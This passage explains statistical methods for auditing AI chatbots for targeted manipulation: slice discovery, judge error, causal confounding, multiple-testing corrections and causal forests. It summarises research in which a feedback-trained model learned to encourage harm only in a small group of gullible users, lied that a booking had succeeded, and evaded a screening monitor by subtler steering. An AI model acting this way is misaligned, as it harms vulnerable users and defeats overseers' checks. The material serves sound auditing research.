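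Every test behind these gains used a group that the researchers could define in advance, but an auditor needs the methods to find groups nobody has thought of. CB-SLICE is also awkward to apply to commercial chatbots because they aren't concept bottleneck models. The auditor would have to label the transcripts with concepts like "asks for reassurance" and train a stand-in model to predict the judge's scores from those labels. The explanations would then describe the stand-in and the judge rather than the chatbot.

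### How often people misread a slice

Someone has to work out what the examples in a slice have in common, and people often get this wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning slices of photographs in which a model had tried to detect everyday objects such as trains and broccoli. Of the 60 slices, 20 came from Domino, 20 came from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random samples of the model's errors. Each student saw 12 slices and, for each one, wrote down the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. Each slice went to three students.

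The researchers then gathered new photographs that fit each description. They counted a guess as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object overall. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 guesses.

| Source of the slice | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 27% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 51% |
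| Random errors | 35% | 65% |
| All | 51% | 49% |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. The most worrying result for an auditor is that convincing slices were no more reliable than messy ones. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown fitted the student's description, the guess was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms' design causes this. An algorithm that looks for errors can select the failures from a group on which the model does well overall, and the viewer never sees the successes.

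The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. The slices contained photographs of familiar objects. Long conversations are probably harder to summarise than these photographs, though the study didn't test this.

An auditor should therefore treat a description as a guess and check it on other transcripts. Keyword searches are a poor way to find transcripts that fit the description, since a search for "widow" misses a user who writes "since John passed". Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, describe SemSlicer, a tool that turns a description into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text in a dataset. The auditor could ask "Does the user mention a recent bereavement?" and then compare the manipulation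 rate in transcripts marked yes with the rate in those marked no. The yes group includes everyone who fits the description, including people whom the AI treated well.

### Replacing model error with a manipulation score

An auditor can use these methods by replacing the model's error with a judge's manipulation score. The judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes matter a lot when manipulation is rare.

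Take 10,000 transcripts, of which 200 are truly manipulative. The judge catches 90% of those, or 180. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. The share of flagged transcripts that are really manipulative is

180 / (180 + 490) = 27%

so nearly three in four are false alarms. A stricter judge that caught 70% and had a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 140 real cases and 98 false ones, which raises the share to 59% but misses 60 manipulative conversations instead of 20.

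If false alarms fell evenly across all kinds of conversation, a slice search could cope with them, because they would raise every group's rate by a similar amount. The trouble starts when the judge is more trigger-happy about some topics than others. Suppose it tends to mistake ordinary sympathy for emotional manipulation:

| Group of 400 transcripts | Truly manipulative | False-alarm rate | Flagged |
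|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 8 (2%) | 5% | 27 (6.7%) |
| Money worries | 40 (10%) | 5% | 54 (13.5%) |
| Bereavement | 0 | 20% | 80 (20%) |

The search would put bereavement first, although the AI manipulated nobody in that group, and the real problem with money worries would come second. There is a standard correction for a judge's mistakes:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

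For money worries this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 10%, which is right. For bereavement, using the overall false-alarm rate of 5% would give 18%, when the true figure is zero. The auditor therefore has to measure the judge's mistakes inside the slice, by having people read a random sample of its transcripts, both flagged and unflagged. If they read 30 random flagged transcripts about bereavement and find no manipulation, it is unlikely that more than about 10% of all the flagged bereavement transcripts contain any.

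A second judge would help only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's, and two language models may well misread sympathy in the same way. A judge that sees the user's messages may also score an identical reply as more manipulative because the user sounds fragile, which would make it look as if the AI targets fragile users. Hiding the user's messages prevents this, but then the judge can't tell whether a warning about a scam was justified.

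### A model that learned to target 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes the kind of problem that slice discovery should be good at finding. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a second language model.

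In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to use drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call gameable, gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The background text implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise the others properly. It did so even when the background text didn't mention gullibility, so it could use other cues.

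The researchers ran two standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language, but these did not reveal this. Even models trained only with gameable users often scored no worse than before the training. Models trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. A benchmark question gives no sign that its author is gullible, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour.

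The fixes they tried could make detection harder. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data in some runs, improved benchmark scores but barely reduced harm in the therapy setting. In a separate setting where a chatbot failed to book a ticket, ordinary training taught it to claim that the booking had gone through. When GPT-4o-mini was used to screen out harmful conversations during training, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking. GPT-4o-mini detected blatant harm but often missed this subtler kind, and a slice search using a similar judge would miss it too.

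Reading the model's reasoning may not expose the targeting either. The researchers had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying, and that reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

If such a model manipulated all of the 2% and nobody else, an audit of 10,000 conversations would contain 200 manipulative ones, as in the worked example above. The judge would flag 90% of that group and 5% of everyone else. A slice search should find a difference this large easily, provided the audit includes gameable users and the embedding captures whatever sets them apart. Once the auditor has a guess about the trigger, they can test it more directly by sending the model two nearly identical opening messages that differ only in the user's character traits and comparing the replies. The researchers used this test for illustration.

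The experiment shows that training can produce targeting, but not how often it does so in commercial products. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. But the researchers decided which users would reward harmful behaviour, and no real people took part.

### SIM-VAIL and the limits of simulated users

Auditors can also decide in advance which kinds of user to test and have a language model play them. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called SIM-VAIL in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. The language model played each of the 30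 resulting profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but they also depended on the combination of condition and aim. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder mostly received safe replies unless they sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with something risky. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims received less concerning replies. Scores also differed widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0, GPT-5 was next best at 3.0, and Grok 4 did worst. A search with broad slices such as "users with obsessive-compulsive disorder" would have missed much of this variation.

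The scores cover more than manipulation, since a chatbot that agrees with a delusion scores badly even if it isn't trying to steer anyone. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with those of 27 clinicians, slightly higher than the 0.41 between one clinician and another. This mostly shows how hard these conversations are to rate.

Weilnhammer and colleagues regard their results as a minimum estimate of the risk, because 30 profiles can't represent the variety of real patients. But the scores might also be too high, because the simulated users, unlike ordinary users, had instructions to provoke a failure. The profiles are approximations written by a language model, and the researchers tested the models without the safety filters and memory of the consumer products.

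The most basic limit of a manipulation audit is that simulated users have no beliefs or savings of their own. Simulations can measure how often an AI tries to manipulate a certain kind of user, but testing whether such people would actually be manipulated requires human participants.

Simulation allows an unusually clean comparison. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of each of 30 simulated people, one in distress and the other equally distressed but also delusional. Both versions began with the same opening turns. Delusion reduced the rate at which chatbots directed users to help by a factor of up to 4.5. Because the researchers fixed the delusion beforehand, the chatbot's replies could not have affected which users counted as delusional. An auditor who picks out delusional conversations from real transcripts afterwards cannot rule out that influence.

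### Why a slice is not a causal subgroup

A high manipulation score for a slice means that the AI behaved badly in those conversations, or the judge thought it did, but the people in them may not have changed their minds more than others. To estimate the treatment effect for these people, the auditor needs similar people who did not talk to the manipulating AI, and many slices have no such comparison group. In the DeepMind audit, people in the control condition read cards instead of chatting, so none of them could belong to a slice like "users who told the AI they were scared".

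Giving the comparison group a neutral chatbot doesn't solve the problem, because a user's later messages reflect both the person and what the AI has already said to them. SIM-VAIL rewrote single messages to show how strongly the two sides affect each other. Making the user's message calmer made the chatbot's next reply less concerning. Rewriting the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply made its later replies less concerning for at least five turns.

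Grouping people by such messages can make an effect appear where none exists. In a hypothetical audit, each arm has 1,000 people, half of them firm in their views and half wavering. The manipulating AI has no effect on anyone's choice. In both arms, 20% of firm people and 60% of waverers choose the option it promotes. But it does change who argues back. With the neutral chatbot, half of each type argue at some point. The manipulating AI is pushy, which provokes 90% of firm people into arguing but intimidates waverers, so only 10% of them argue.

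| | Neutral chatbot | Manipulating AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued back | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | −16 points |
| Did not argue | 200 of 500 (40%) | 280 of 500 (56%) | +16 points |
| Everyone | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0 |

An auditor who grouped people by whether they argued would wrongly report that the AI moves those who don't argue by 16 points. The whole difference arises because the people who didn't argue with the manipulating AI are mostly waverers, whereas those who didn't argue with the neutral chatbot are an even mix. The error is easy to believe because meek people sound susceptible, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

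The same mistake can hide a real effect. Suppose the AI works by frightening people. Frightened people choose the promoted option 60% of the time and calm people 20% of the time, whichever chatbot they used. The neutral chatbot leaves 25% of people frightened, so 30% choose the option. The manipulating AI leaves 75% frightened, so 50% choose it, and its true effect is 20 percentage points. But if the auditor compares frightened people only with frightened people and calm people only with calm people, the measured effect is zero in both groups, because these comparisons leave out the AI's effect on how many people are frightened.

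### Which text is safe to use

Text is safe for defining a subgroup if the person wrote it before the AI could influence them and if people in every arm had the same chance to write it. Written answers to a questionnaire completed before the conversation qualify, and so does the user's first message if the user writes first. If the AI writes first, the user's first message is safe only when every user in every arm gets the same greeting.

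Everything in the later conversation is unsafe to use for defining groups, including non-text features such as the number of turns. People may leave early because the AI annoyed them. In SIM-VAIL, the simulated user could end a conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed, so short conversations were often bad.

Traits that a language model infers from a full transcript are also unsafe, even if the AI can't change the trait itself. For example, a chatbot can get a user to reveal that she is a widow by asking about her family. If the manipulating AI asks such questions more often than the neutral one, the users identified as widows in its arm will include more people who are reticent, so the widows in the two arms won't be comparable. Embedding the whole transcript causes the same problem, because the clusters also reflect whatever the AI brought up, but the problem is harder to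 see.

Slices of complete transcripts still give developers examples of bad behaviour to fix. To look for evidence of targeting, the auditor can cluster only the users' opening messages and then compare the manipulation scores of the AI's replies across clusters. A higher score in one cluster means that the AI manipulates users who open that way more than it manipulates others, though it may be responding to a correlated feature rather than the one the auditor noticed.

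The auditor can also use opening messages to link the slice search to the search for susceptible people. Before assigning conditions, the auditor asks every participant, including those who will only read cards, to write the first message they would send. Whether a participant's message falls in a given cluster is then a pre-treatment trait, which the auditor can add to a causal forest alongside age and education.

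## How searching produces false subgroups and how to confirm real ones

Recording more traits lets an auditor describe susceptible people more precisely, but it also creates more groups that can look susceptible by chance. The 20 yes-or-no traits in the invented audit, combined up to three at a time, define 9,920 groups, more than twice the number of participants. If none of the traits matters and the auditor compares each group with everyone else at the usual 5% significance level, about 496 groups will show a significant difference. About half of those will look more susceptible than everyone else, and half less.

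Because the groups overlap, false results tend to occur together. If people who live alone look susceptible by chance, those who live alone and rent often will too, as will those who live alone and have no degree. An auditor could mistake these for separate findings that support one another.

Flexible methods search just as many groups without listing them. A tree with three levels and 20 traits compares only 130 splits: 20 at the top, 19 in each of the two branches, and 18 in each of the four below. But the data determine which 130 splits it compares, and any of the 9,120 three-trait groups could have become a leaf. Continuous traits widen the search further because they have many possible cut-offs.

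Auditors add to the problem when they choose how many groups to form or which comparison to report after seeing the results. Bi and colleagues warn that this bias can remain even after a final test on an independent sample, because the auditor may have picked the claim from many candidates.

### Why the winning group's effect is too large

Suppose the AI moves all 4,000 people by exactly 2 points, and each trait is present in half of them. A three-trait group then has about 500 members, and its estimated effect has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The largest of the 9,120 estimates would typically be around 8 points. If the auditor measured the same group again with new participants, the estimate would be 2 points on average.

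Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this mistake circular analysis, or "double dipping", because researchers use the same data to select something and to measure it. In a simulation from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, the brain responds equally to conditions A and B. The analyst picks a region that responds more to A than to a third condition, D, which favours places where noise raised the response to A. In that region, A appears to produce a stronger response than B, with a p-value below 0.01. The false difference disappears when the analyst picks the region using independent data.

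The mistake was common in brain imaging. Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found it in 57 of the 134 brain-scan papers that five leading journals published in one year.

A related error arises when researchers group cases by a noisy starting measurement. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons grouped by their activity before a manipulation. Afterwards, the quiet neurons seem to become more active and the busy ones less so. Some neurons were quiet at first only by chance and would have moved back towards their usual level anyway. People's first views in an audit would also shift this way, but in both arms, so comparing the arms cancels out the shift. That comparison doesn't remove the bias from picking the largest of many gaps.

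Selection also exaggerates real effects. In the invented audit, the real gap between people who live alone and everyone else is 5.6 points, and the estimate of it has a standard error of 2.1. To pass a test strict enough for 9,920 groups, the estimated gap has to be at least 9.6 points. The group has about a 3% chance of passing, and if it does, the estimate will be at least 70% too large.

### Corrections for the number of groups tested

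The strictest common safeguard controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false finding. With m groups and an acceptable error rate α, the Bonferroni correction accepts a group only if

p ≤ α / m

This correction works however much the groups overlap. For 9,920 groups and an α of 5%, the limit is about 0.000005. That is too strict for the living-alone group, but the widowed group would still pass about 95% of the time because its gap of 28 points is more than six standard errors. So searching can still find extreme effects after the correction, provided the auditor recorded the right trait.

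A looser safeguard controls the false discovery rate, the average share of reported groups that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / m

and reports the first k groups, where q is the share of false findings the auditor will tolerate. Suppose an auditor tests ten groups. The four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.021, and the rest are above 0.05. With α at 5%, the Bonferroni limit is 0.005, so only one group passes. With q at 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so three pass.

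The guarantee is an average over many audits, so it is weak evidence about any single list. It can also mislead when groups overlap. A list of 50 groups might contain 45 variants of one real group, "lives alone", and five unrelated false groups. Five of the list's six distinct claims would then be wrong, even though only 10% of its groups are false.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that the procedure's guarantee holds in large samples if the groups don't overlap, or if the quantity measured is yes-or-no, such as whether a prediction was wrong. The proof doesn't cover treatment effects in overlapping subgroups, although they expect the procedure to work more widely.

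The p-values also have to be accurate. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates 1,000 observations divided among 26 groups, about 38 in each, and combines several tests with Benjamini–Hochberg. One of these tests, CEL, detects more real differences than the ordinary t-test, especially when outcomes are skewed. The choice of test could therefore matter for audits that measure how much money people give up, since most people may give up nothing and a few may give up a lot.

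A permutation test takes the overlap into account directly. The auditor subtracts the average effect from the scores of everyone who met the AI, shuffles the treatment labels, reruns the whole search and records the largest gap it finds. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose largest gap is at least the real one) / (B + 1)

If the AI moved everyone by the same amount, this p-value would fall below 5% about 5% of the time, however complicated the search. A low value is evidence that effects vary, but the winning group may only overlap with the people who are really susceptible. The test covers only the steps the auditor can rerun. If someone looked at the first results and decided by eye to drop two traits, a computer can't repeat that decision on shuffled data.

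Clusters of opening messages are less of a problem than clusters that depend on the outcome. Bi and colleagues point out that a clustering algorithm returns groups even when the population has none, so testing whether the clusters differ in the features that formed them is circular. But if the auditor forms the clusters without using anyone's outcome, the estimated effect in each one is unbiased, and testing 30 clusters requires only a correction for 30 tests.

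### Testing the predictions of any machine-learning model

In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) check whether a model's predictions contain any useful information about who is affected more, instead of trying to find the exact effect for every combination of traits. The check is valid even if the model is inaccurate. They randomly split the participants into two halves and train the model on the first. For any person, the model predicts the treatment effect, S(X), and the outcome without treatment, B(X). They then keep the model unchanged and run three analyses on the second half.

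The best linear predictor comes from the regression

Y = a + b × B(X) + β₁(W − e) + β₂(W − e)(S(X) − S̄) + error

where W is 1 for people who met the AI and 0 for others, e is the probability of meeting it, and S̄ is the mean of S(X). The coefficient β₁ is the average effect, and

β₂ = Cov(τ(X), S(X)) / Var(S(X))

where τ(X) is the true CATE. If the predictions are perfect, β₂ is 1. If the AI affects everyone equally or the predictions are pure noise, it is 0. A β₂ clearly above 0 is therefore evidence both that effects vary and that the model has captured some of the variation.

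To estimate the sorted group effects, the analyst ranks people by predicted effect, divides them into bands such as fifths, and estimates the actual effect in each band. The third analysis compares the average traits of the most and least affected bands. It might show a mean age of 61 in the most affected fifth and 48 in the least affected. That difference wouldn't establish that age causes the larger effect or provide an age cut-off for defining the subgroup.

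A lucky division of the data can produce a striking result, and an analyst may be tempted to keep trying until one appears. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis over many random divisions (100 in their examples), take the median p-value and double it. The doubled median is below 0.05 only if at least half of the divisions give p-values below 0.025. If there is no effect, only 2.5% of divisions do so on average. At least half can therefore do so in no more than 5% of experiments, because otherwise the average would be higher than 2.5%. For confidence intervals, they take the median lower and upper limits of the 95% intervals, and guarantee only 90% coverage.

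They tried the method on an experiment in 162 Moroccan villages, in which a lender began offering small loans in one village of each matched pair. The data cover 5,551 households. The table shows the results, in dirhams, from a penalised regression called the elastic net.

| Outcome | Average effect | β₂ (p-value) | Effect in most affected fifth | Effect in least affected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
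| Amount borrowed | 1,163 | 0.24 (0.060) | 2,678 | −197 |
| Output of household business | 5,096 | 0.26 (0.008) | 22,070 | −2,882 |
| Profit of household business | 1,554 | 0.24 (0.008) | 10,707 | −1,227 |
| Monthly consumption | −59 | 0.15 (0.270) | 60 | −342 |

Although the average effect on profit was not significant, the fifth of households with the highest predicted effects gained substantially. The β₂ of 0.24 means that the model exaggerated the differences between households. Where it predicted a difference of 100 dirhams, the real difference averaged about 24. The choice of model also mattered, since β₂ for output had a p-value of 0.385 with a random forest.

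Fifths are too coarse to detect a very small group. In the invented audit, the half of the data kept for testing would contain about 40 widowed people. Even if the model put all of them in the top fifth, they would make up only 10% of it. The effect would be 4.8 points in that fifth and 2 in the bottom fifth, a difference of about one standard error. The method allows unequal bands, and a top band of 2% would show a gap of more than four standard errors, provided the auditor chose that size beforehand. The rank-weighted measures used for uplift models test the same ranking without fixed bands.

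*Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) gives another way to calculate the uncertainty of sorted group effects. It warns that machine learning may miss real differences when an experiment includes few people but measures many traits.

The calibration test in the grf causal forest software is a shortcut to the same idea. It fits

Y − m̂(X) = b₁ τ̄ (W − ê) + b₂(τ̂(X) − τ̄)(W − ê) + error

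where m̂(X) is the predicted outcome, τ̂(X) is the forest's predicted effect and τ̄ is the mean of those predictions. The coefficient b₂ has the same meaning as β₂. Each person's prediction comes from trees that left that person out, so the test doesn't require the auditor to set aside half of the data. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the trees that predict one person's effect learned from the other people in the same test.

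### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An auditor may want to browse the results and still make reliable statements about whichever group catches the eye. Cherian and Candès make this possible with bounds that hold for all groups simultaneously. Their work concerns prediction errors, but an auditor could replace the error with the transformed outcome from uplift modelling, whose average in any group is that group's treatment effect. For a group G that makes up a share P(G) of the sample, the lower bound on how far its effect exceeds the overall average is

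lower bound = estimated gap − t* × s(G) / P(G)²

The scaling factor s(G) adjusts for group size. To find t*, the auditor repeatedly resamples the participants with replacement, each time recalculating every group's gap and recording the largest scaled deviation from the original estimates. The 95th percentile of these deviations is t*. In large samples, there is a 95% chance that every lower bound is correct, including those for groups the auditor noticed only afterwards.

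With the scaling, the margin for a group of 2% is 5 times the margin for a group of 50%, as it would be for ordinary confidence intervals, rather than 625 times. The scaling works only above a minimum group size, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% in their examples. Below that, halving the size of a group quadruples its margin. The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In their simulations, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 or 200 data points, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600.

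Cherian and Candès distinguish flagging a group as badly treated from certifying that a group is safe. Controlling the false discovery rate may be enough for flagging, since a false flag usually just leads to an extra investigation. A false certificate could leave people unprotected, so certification needs bounds that hold for all groups at once. When they examined COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, they allowed 10% of their flags to be false and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for a false-positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average.

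Upper bounds work the same way, and they show that a modest audit can give little reassurance about small groups. In the invented audit, bounds that covered all 9,920 groups would have a margin of roughly 20 points for a group of 80. Even if such a group appeared exactly average, the auditor could not rule out that the AI moved its members 15 points more than other people.

### Potassium in the VANISH trial

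The VANISH trial shows how hard it can be to judge a subgroup that several methods have found. It compared the drugs vasopressin and norepinephrine in 408 patients with septic shock in English intensive care units. After 28 days, 30.9% of the vasopressin group and 27.5% of the norepinephrine group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data*, searched the data for patients who responded differently, using 49 traits recorded at the start. They tried three methods:

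| Method | Result for blood potassium |
|---|---|
| A separate test for each trait | Odds ratio for survival 0.435 for each standard deviation of potassium, p = 0.0004 |
| Penalised regression with all traits | Kept potassium, along with eight other traits |
| Causal forest | Most common first split, at an average of 4.68 mmol/L |

Vasopressin appeared to raise survival by 6.9 percentage points (95% interval −3.2 to 16.9) at or below 4.68 and to lower it by 25.7 points (14.6 to 36.8) above 4.68.

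The separate tests provide the best evidence. With 49 traits, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05 / 49 = 0.00102, and potassium passes. Heart disease (p = 0.024) and cancer (p = 0.033) don't, and we would expect about two or three traits to fall below 0.05 by chance. But the correction covers only those 49 tests. The researchers also had to choose an outcome, a way to fill in missing data, and whether to use individual measurements or summary scores of severity. Potassium would still pass if we counted a second family of 49 tests, which would lower the limit to 0.00051, but it would fail if we counted a third, which would lower the limit to 0.00034.

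The forest's calibration test gave a coefficient of 0.732, not far from the ideal value of 1, with a p-value of 0.124. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.63, so the data are also compatible with a coefficient of zero. The test applies to the whole forest's predictions, not specifically to the potassium split, and it can miss one real moderator if the other 48 traits add a lot of noise to those predictions. The result therefore neither refutes the potassium finding nor independently supports it. When the researchers replaced the individual measurements with summary scores, the coefficient was −7.73 and the p-value 0.99, which means the forest's predictions tended to be in the wrong direction.

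Van Vogt and colleagues say that the agreement of their three methods gives them confidence in the results, but this agreement is not three independent pieces of evidence because all three methods used the same 408 patients. If by chance a few more high-potassium patients than expected died after receiving vasopressin, every method would detect the same chance pattern. Agreement does help rule out the possibility that one algorithm's quirks created the pattern, which is useful because Alam and colleagues show that reasonable methods can estimate very different amounts of variation from a single dataset. To rule out chance, researchers need data from other patients.

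The size of the effect is also doubtful, because the researchers used the same patients to choose the cut-off and to measure the effect on either side of it. They acknowledge that their intervals may be too narrow and say that the subgroups should serve only as hypotheses.

They also ran 1,000 simulated trials of 1,000 people each, and the forest identified the right trait every time. But each trial had only one other trait and always contained a real subgroup. The simulations therefore show that the method can find a real subgroup in easy conditions, but they do not show how often it would report a false one when searching 49 traits.

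Kidney damage could plausibly explain this result, since high potassium can accompany it and doctors had already suggested that patients with damaged kidneys gain little from early vasopressin. But 4.68 is within the normal range of 3.5 to 5.5, and an earlier analysis found no significant difference in effect between the most and least severely ill patients. A plausible explanation is also weak evidence when it comes after the result. Most of the 49 traits describe how ill a patient was, so a doctor could probably have explained a result involving many of them. An auditor could just as easily explain a finding that lonely people, or confident people, were especially susceptible.

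### How many people an audit needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, δ is the effect to detect, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the significance level and the power (the chance of detecting the effect). At the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. To detect an effect of 10 points when scores have a standard deviation of 20, the auditor needs

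n = 2 × 400 × 7.85 / 100 ≈ 63

people per arm inside the group, or 126 in total. If the group is 2% of the population, an ordinary audit has to recruit 126 / 0.02 = 6,300 participants to include that many. Correcting for 1,000 candidate groups raises z₁ to 4.06 and the total to about 19,200.

| True effect in the group | People per arm in the group, one test | Audit size, one test | Audit size, 1,000 candidates |
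|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | 6,300 | 19,200 |
| 20 points | 16 | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| 30 points | 7 | 700 | 2,200 |

The nine DeepMind experiments averaged about 1,120 participants, so a subgroup containing 2% of an average experiment's participants would have about seven people in each condition. That is barely enough to detect a 30-point effect if the auditor had named the subgroup in advance.

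These figures apply to showing that the AI has some effect on the group. To call the group susceptible, the auditor must show that the AI affects it more than it affects other people. If the AI moves everyone else by 2 points, the gap to detect is 8 points instead of 10, and the audit needs about 10,000 people for one named group or 30,600 for 1,000 candidates. The figures also assume that the true group is on the list of candidates. Van Vogt and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how large a sample a causal forest requires.

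Holding out data can require fewer participants than correcting for every candidate. An auditor who searches one half of the participants and tests a single rule on the other half needs 6,300 people in each half to detect a 10-point effect, or 12,600 in total, compared with 19,200 with the correction. The smaller sample is enough only if the search finds the right rule, which is far from certain when the first half contains only 126 susceptible people.

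### Confirming a subgroup with new participants

The most convincing test of a subgroup is a new experiment in which the auditor preregisters the rule defining the subgroup, publishing it before collecting the data. Medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require researchers to name subgroups in advance. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that analysing only these subgroups leaves much of the information in a dataset unused. An auditor can address this by searching the data from a first audit freely, then preregistering the subgroups found before running a second audit.

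The rule defining the subgroup must be exact enough for someone else to apply it to new people. "Lost a spouse within the past 12 months" is exact enough, but "socially isolated" is not unless the auditor names a questionnaire and a cut-off. If the rule is a score from a forest or membership of a text cluster, the auditor must save the trained model and use it unchanged. The registration should also specify the outcome, the comparison condition, the version of the AI and the smallest gap that would matter. With one rule and one outcome, the auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple tests.

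Recruiting participants by trait makes the second experiment far smaller. For example, if the auditor recruits equal numbers of recently widowed and other people, then randomly assigns people within each group to the AI or the comparison condition, detecting an 8-point gap takes about 790 participants instead of 10,000. Finding the widowed half may mean screening around 20,000 people, but a screening question takes seconds, much less time than a chatbot conversation. The auditor should hide the question among others, since people who learn that researchers consider them vulnerable may be more guarded. Recruiting through a bereavement charity would be quicker, but its members may differ from other widowed people.

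The auditor shouldn't base the new study's sample size on the first estimate, which is probably too high. If the first audit reported an effect of 15 points and the true effect is 10, a study designed to detect 15 points with 80% power would have 28 people per arm. It would have only a 46% chance of detecting the true effect, so a real subgroup would fail the test more often than not. A failed confirmation is informative only if the study was large enough to rule out a gap that matters.

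A single confirmation still applies to only one country and one AI system. Repeating the test with a different AI can help separate susceptibility from targeting. If several unrelated systems sway widowed people more than others, the cause is more likely how widowed people respond. If only one does, that system may be treating them differently. This inference isn't certain, because systems trained on similar data may have learned similar tactics.

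Repeating the study in other countries can show whether a trait matters as much there, which the DeepMind team's pooled comparison of countries could not show. A significant result in one country and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the countries differ. If the true gap is 8 points in one country and 4 in the other, a study needs about 12,600 people to show that the gaps differ. A more realistic approach is to check whether the gaps point in the same direction and combine the estimates.

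In research on small loans, Chernozhukov and colleagues report that whether a household already had a business has repeatedly predicted how much it benefits, so future studies could preregister that trait. In the Moroccan study, the original researchers tried to predict which households would borrow, but different traits predicted borrowing in different waves of the survey. Chernozhukov and colleagues take this as a sign that these relationships may not be real.

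## What causal forests have found in experiments with persuasive AI

Few researchers have run causal forests on experiments where an AI tried to change people's minds, and most did so only after finishing the main analysis. They have repeatedly found that trust in AI was a trait of the people whose views changed most. Age ranked first among the predictors in some experiments and made no detectable difference in others.

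### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, ran two experiments with a total of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which argued against the theory in the treatment arm and discussed a neutral topic in the control arm. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment arm than in the control arm in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second.

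The traits included age, education, politics, religiosity, use of AI, trust in AI and how important the theory was to the person's worldview. In the first experiment, the forest ranked age as the most important trait, followed by trust in generative AI and conspiracy-mindedness (belief in 15 popular conspiracy theories). In the second, it ranked institutional trust first, followed by trust in generative AI, age and the theory's importance.

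Part of that difference comes from the questionnaires. The researchers didn't ask about institutional trust in the first experiment, and they dropped the questions about the 15 conspiracy theories from the second, so neither measure could appear in both rankings. Trust in AI ranked second in both experiments.

The researchers ran the forests to follow up a linear regression that included all the candidate traits. In the regression, the size of the effect consistently varied only with trust in generative AI and institutional trust. It did not consistently vary with age, although age ranked first in the first forest. The effect may vary with age in a nonlinear way, or age may have ranked higher partly because it has many possible cut-offs.

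A test for variation in the effects was clearly significant (t = 4.97). The predicted effects for people with different combinations of traits ranged from −20.54 to −6.56 points, so the forest predicted a drop in belief for every combination, although some individuals may still have become more convinced of their theory.

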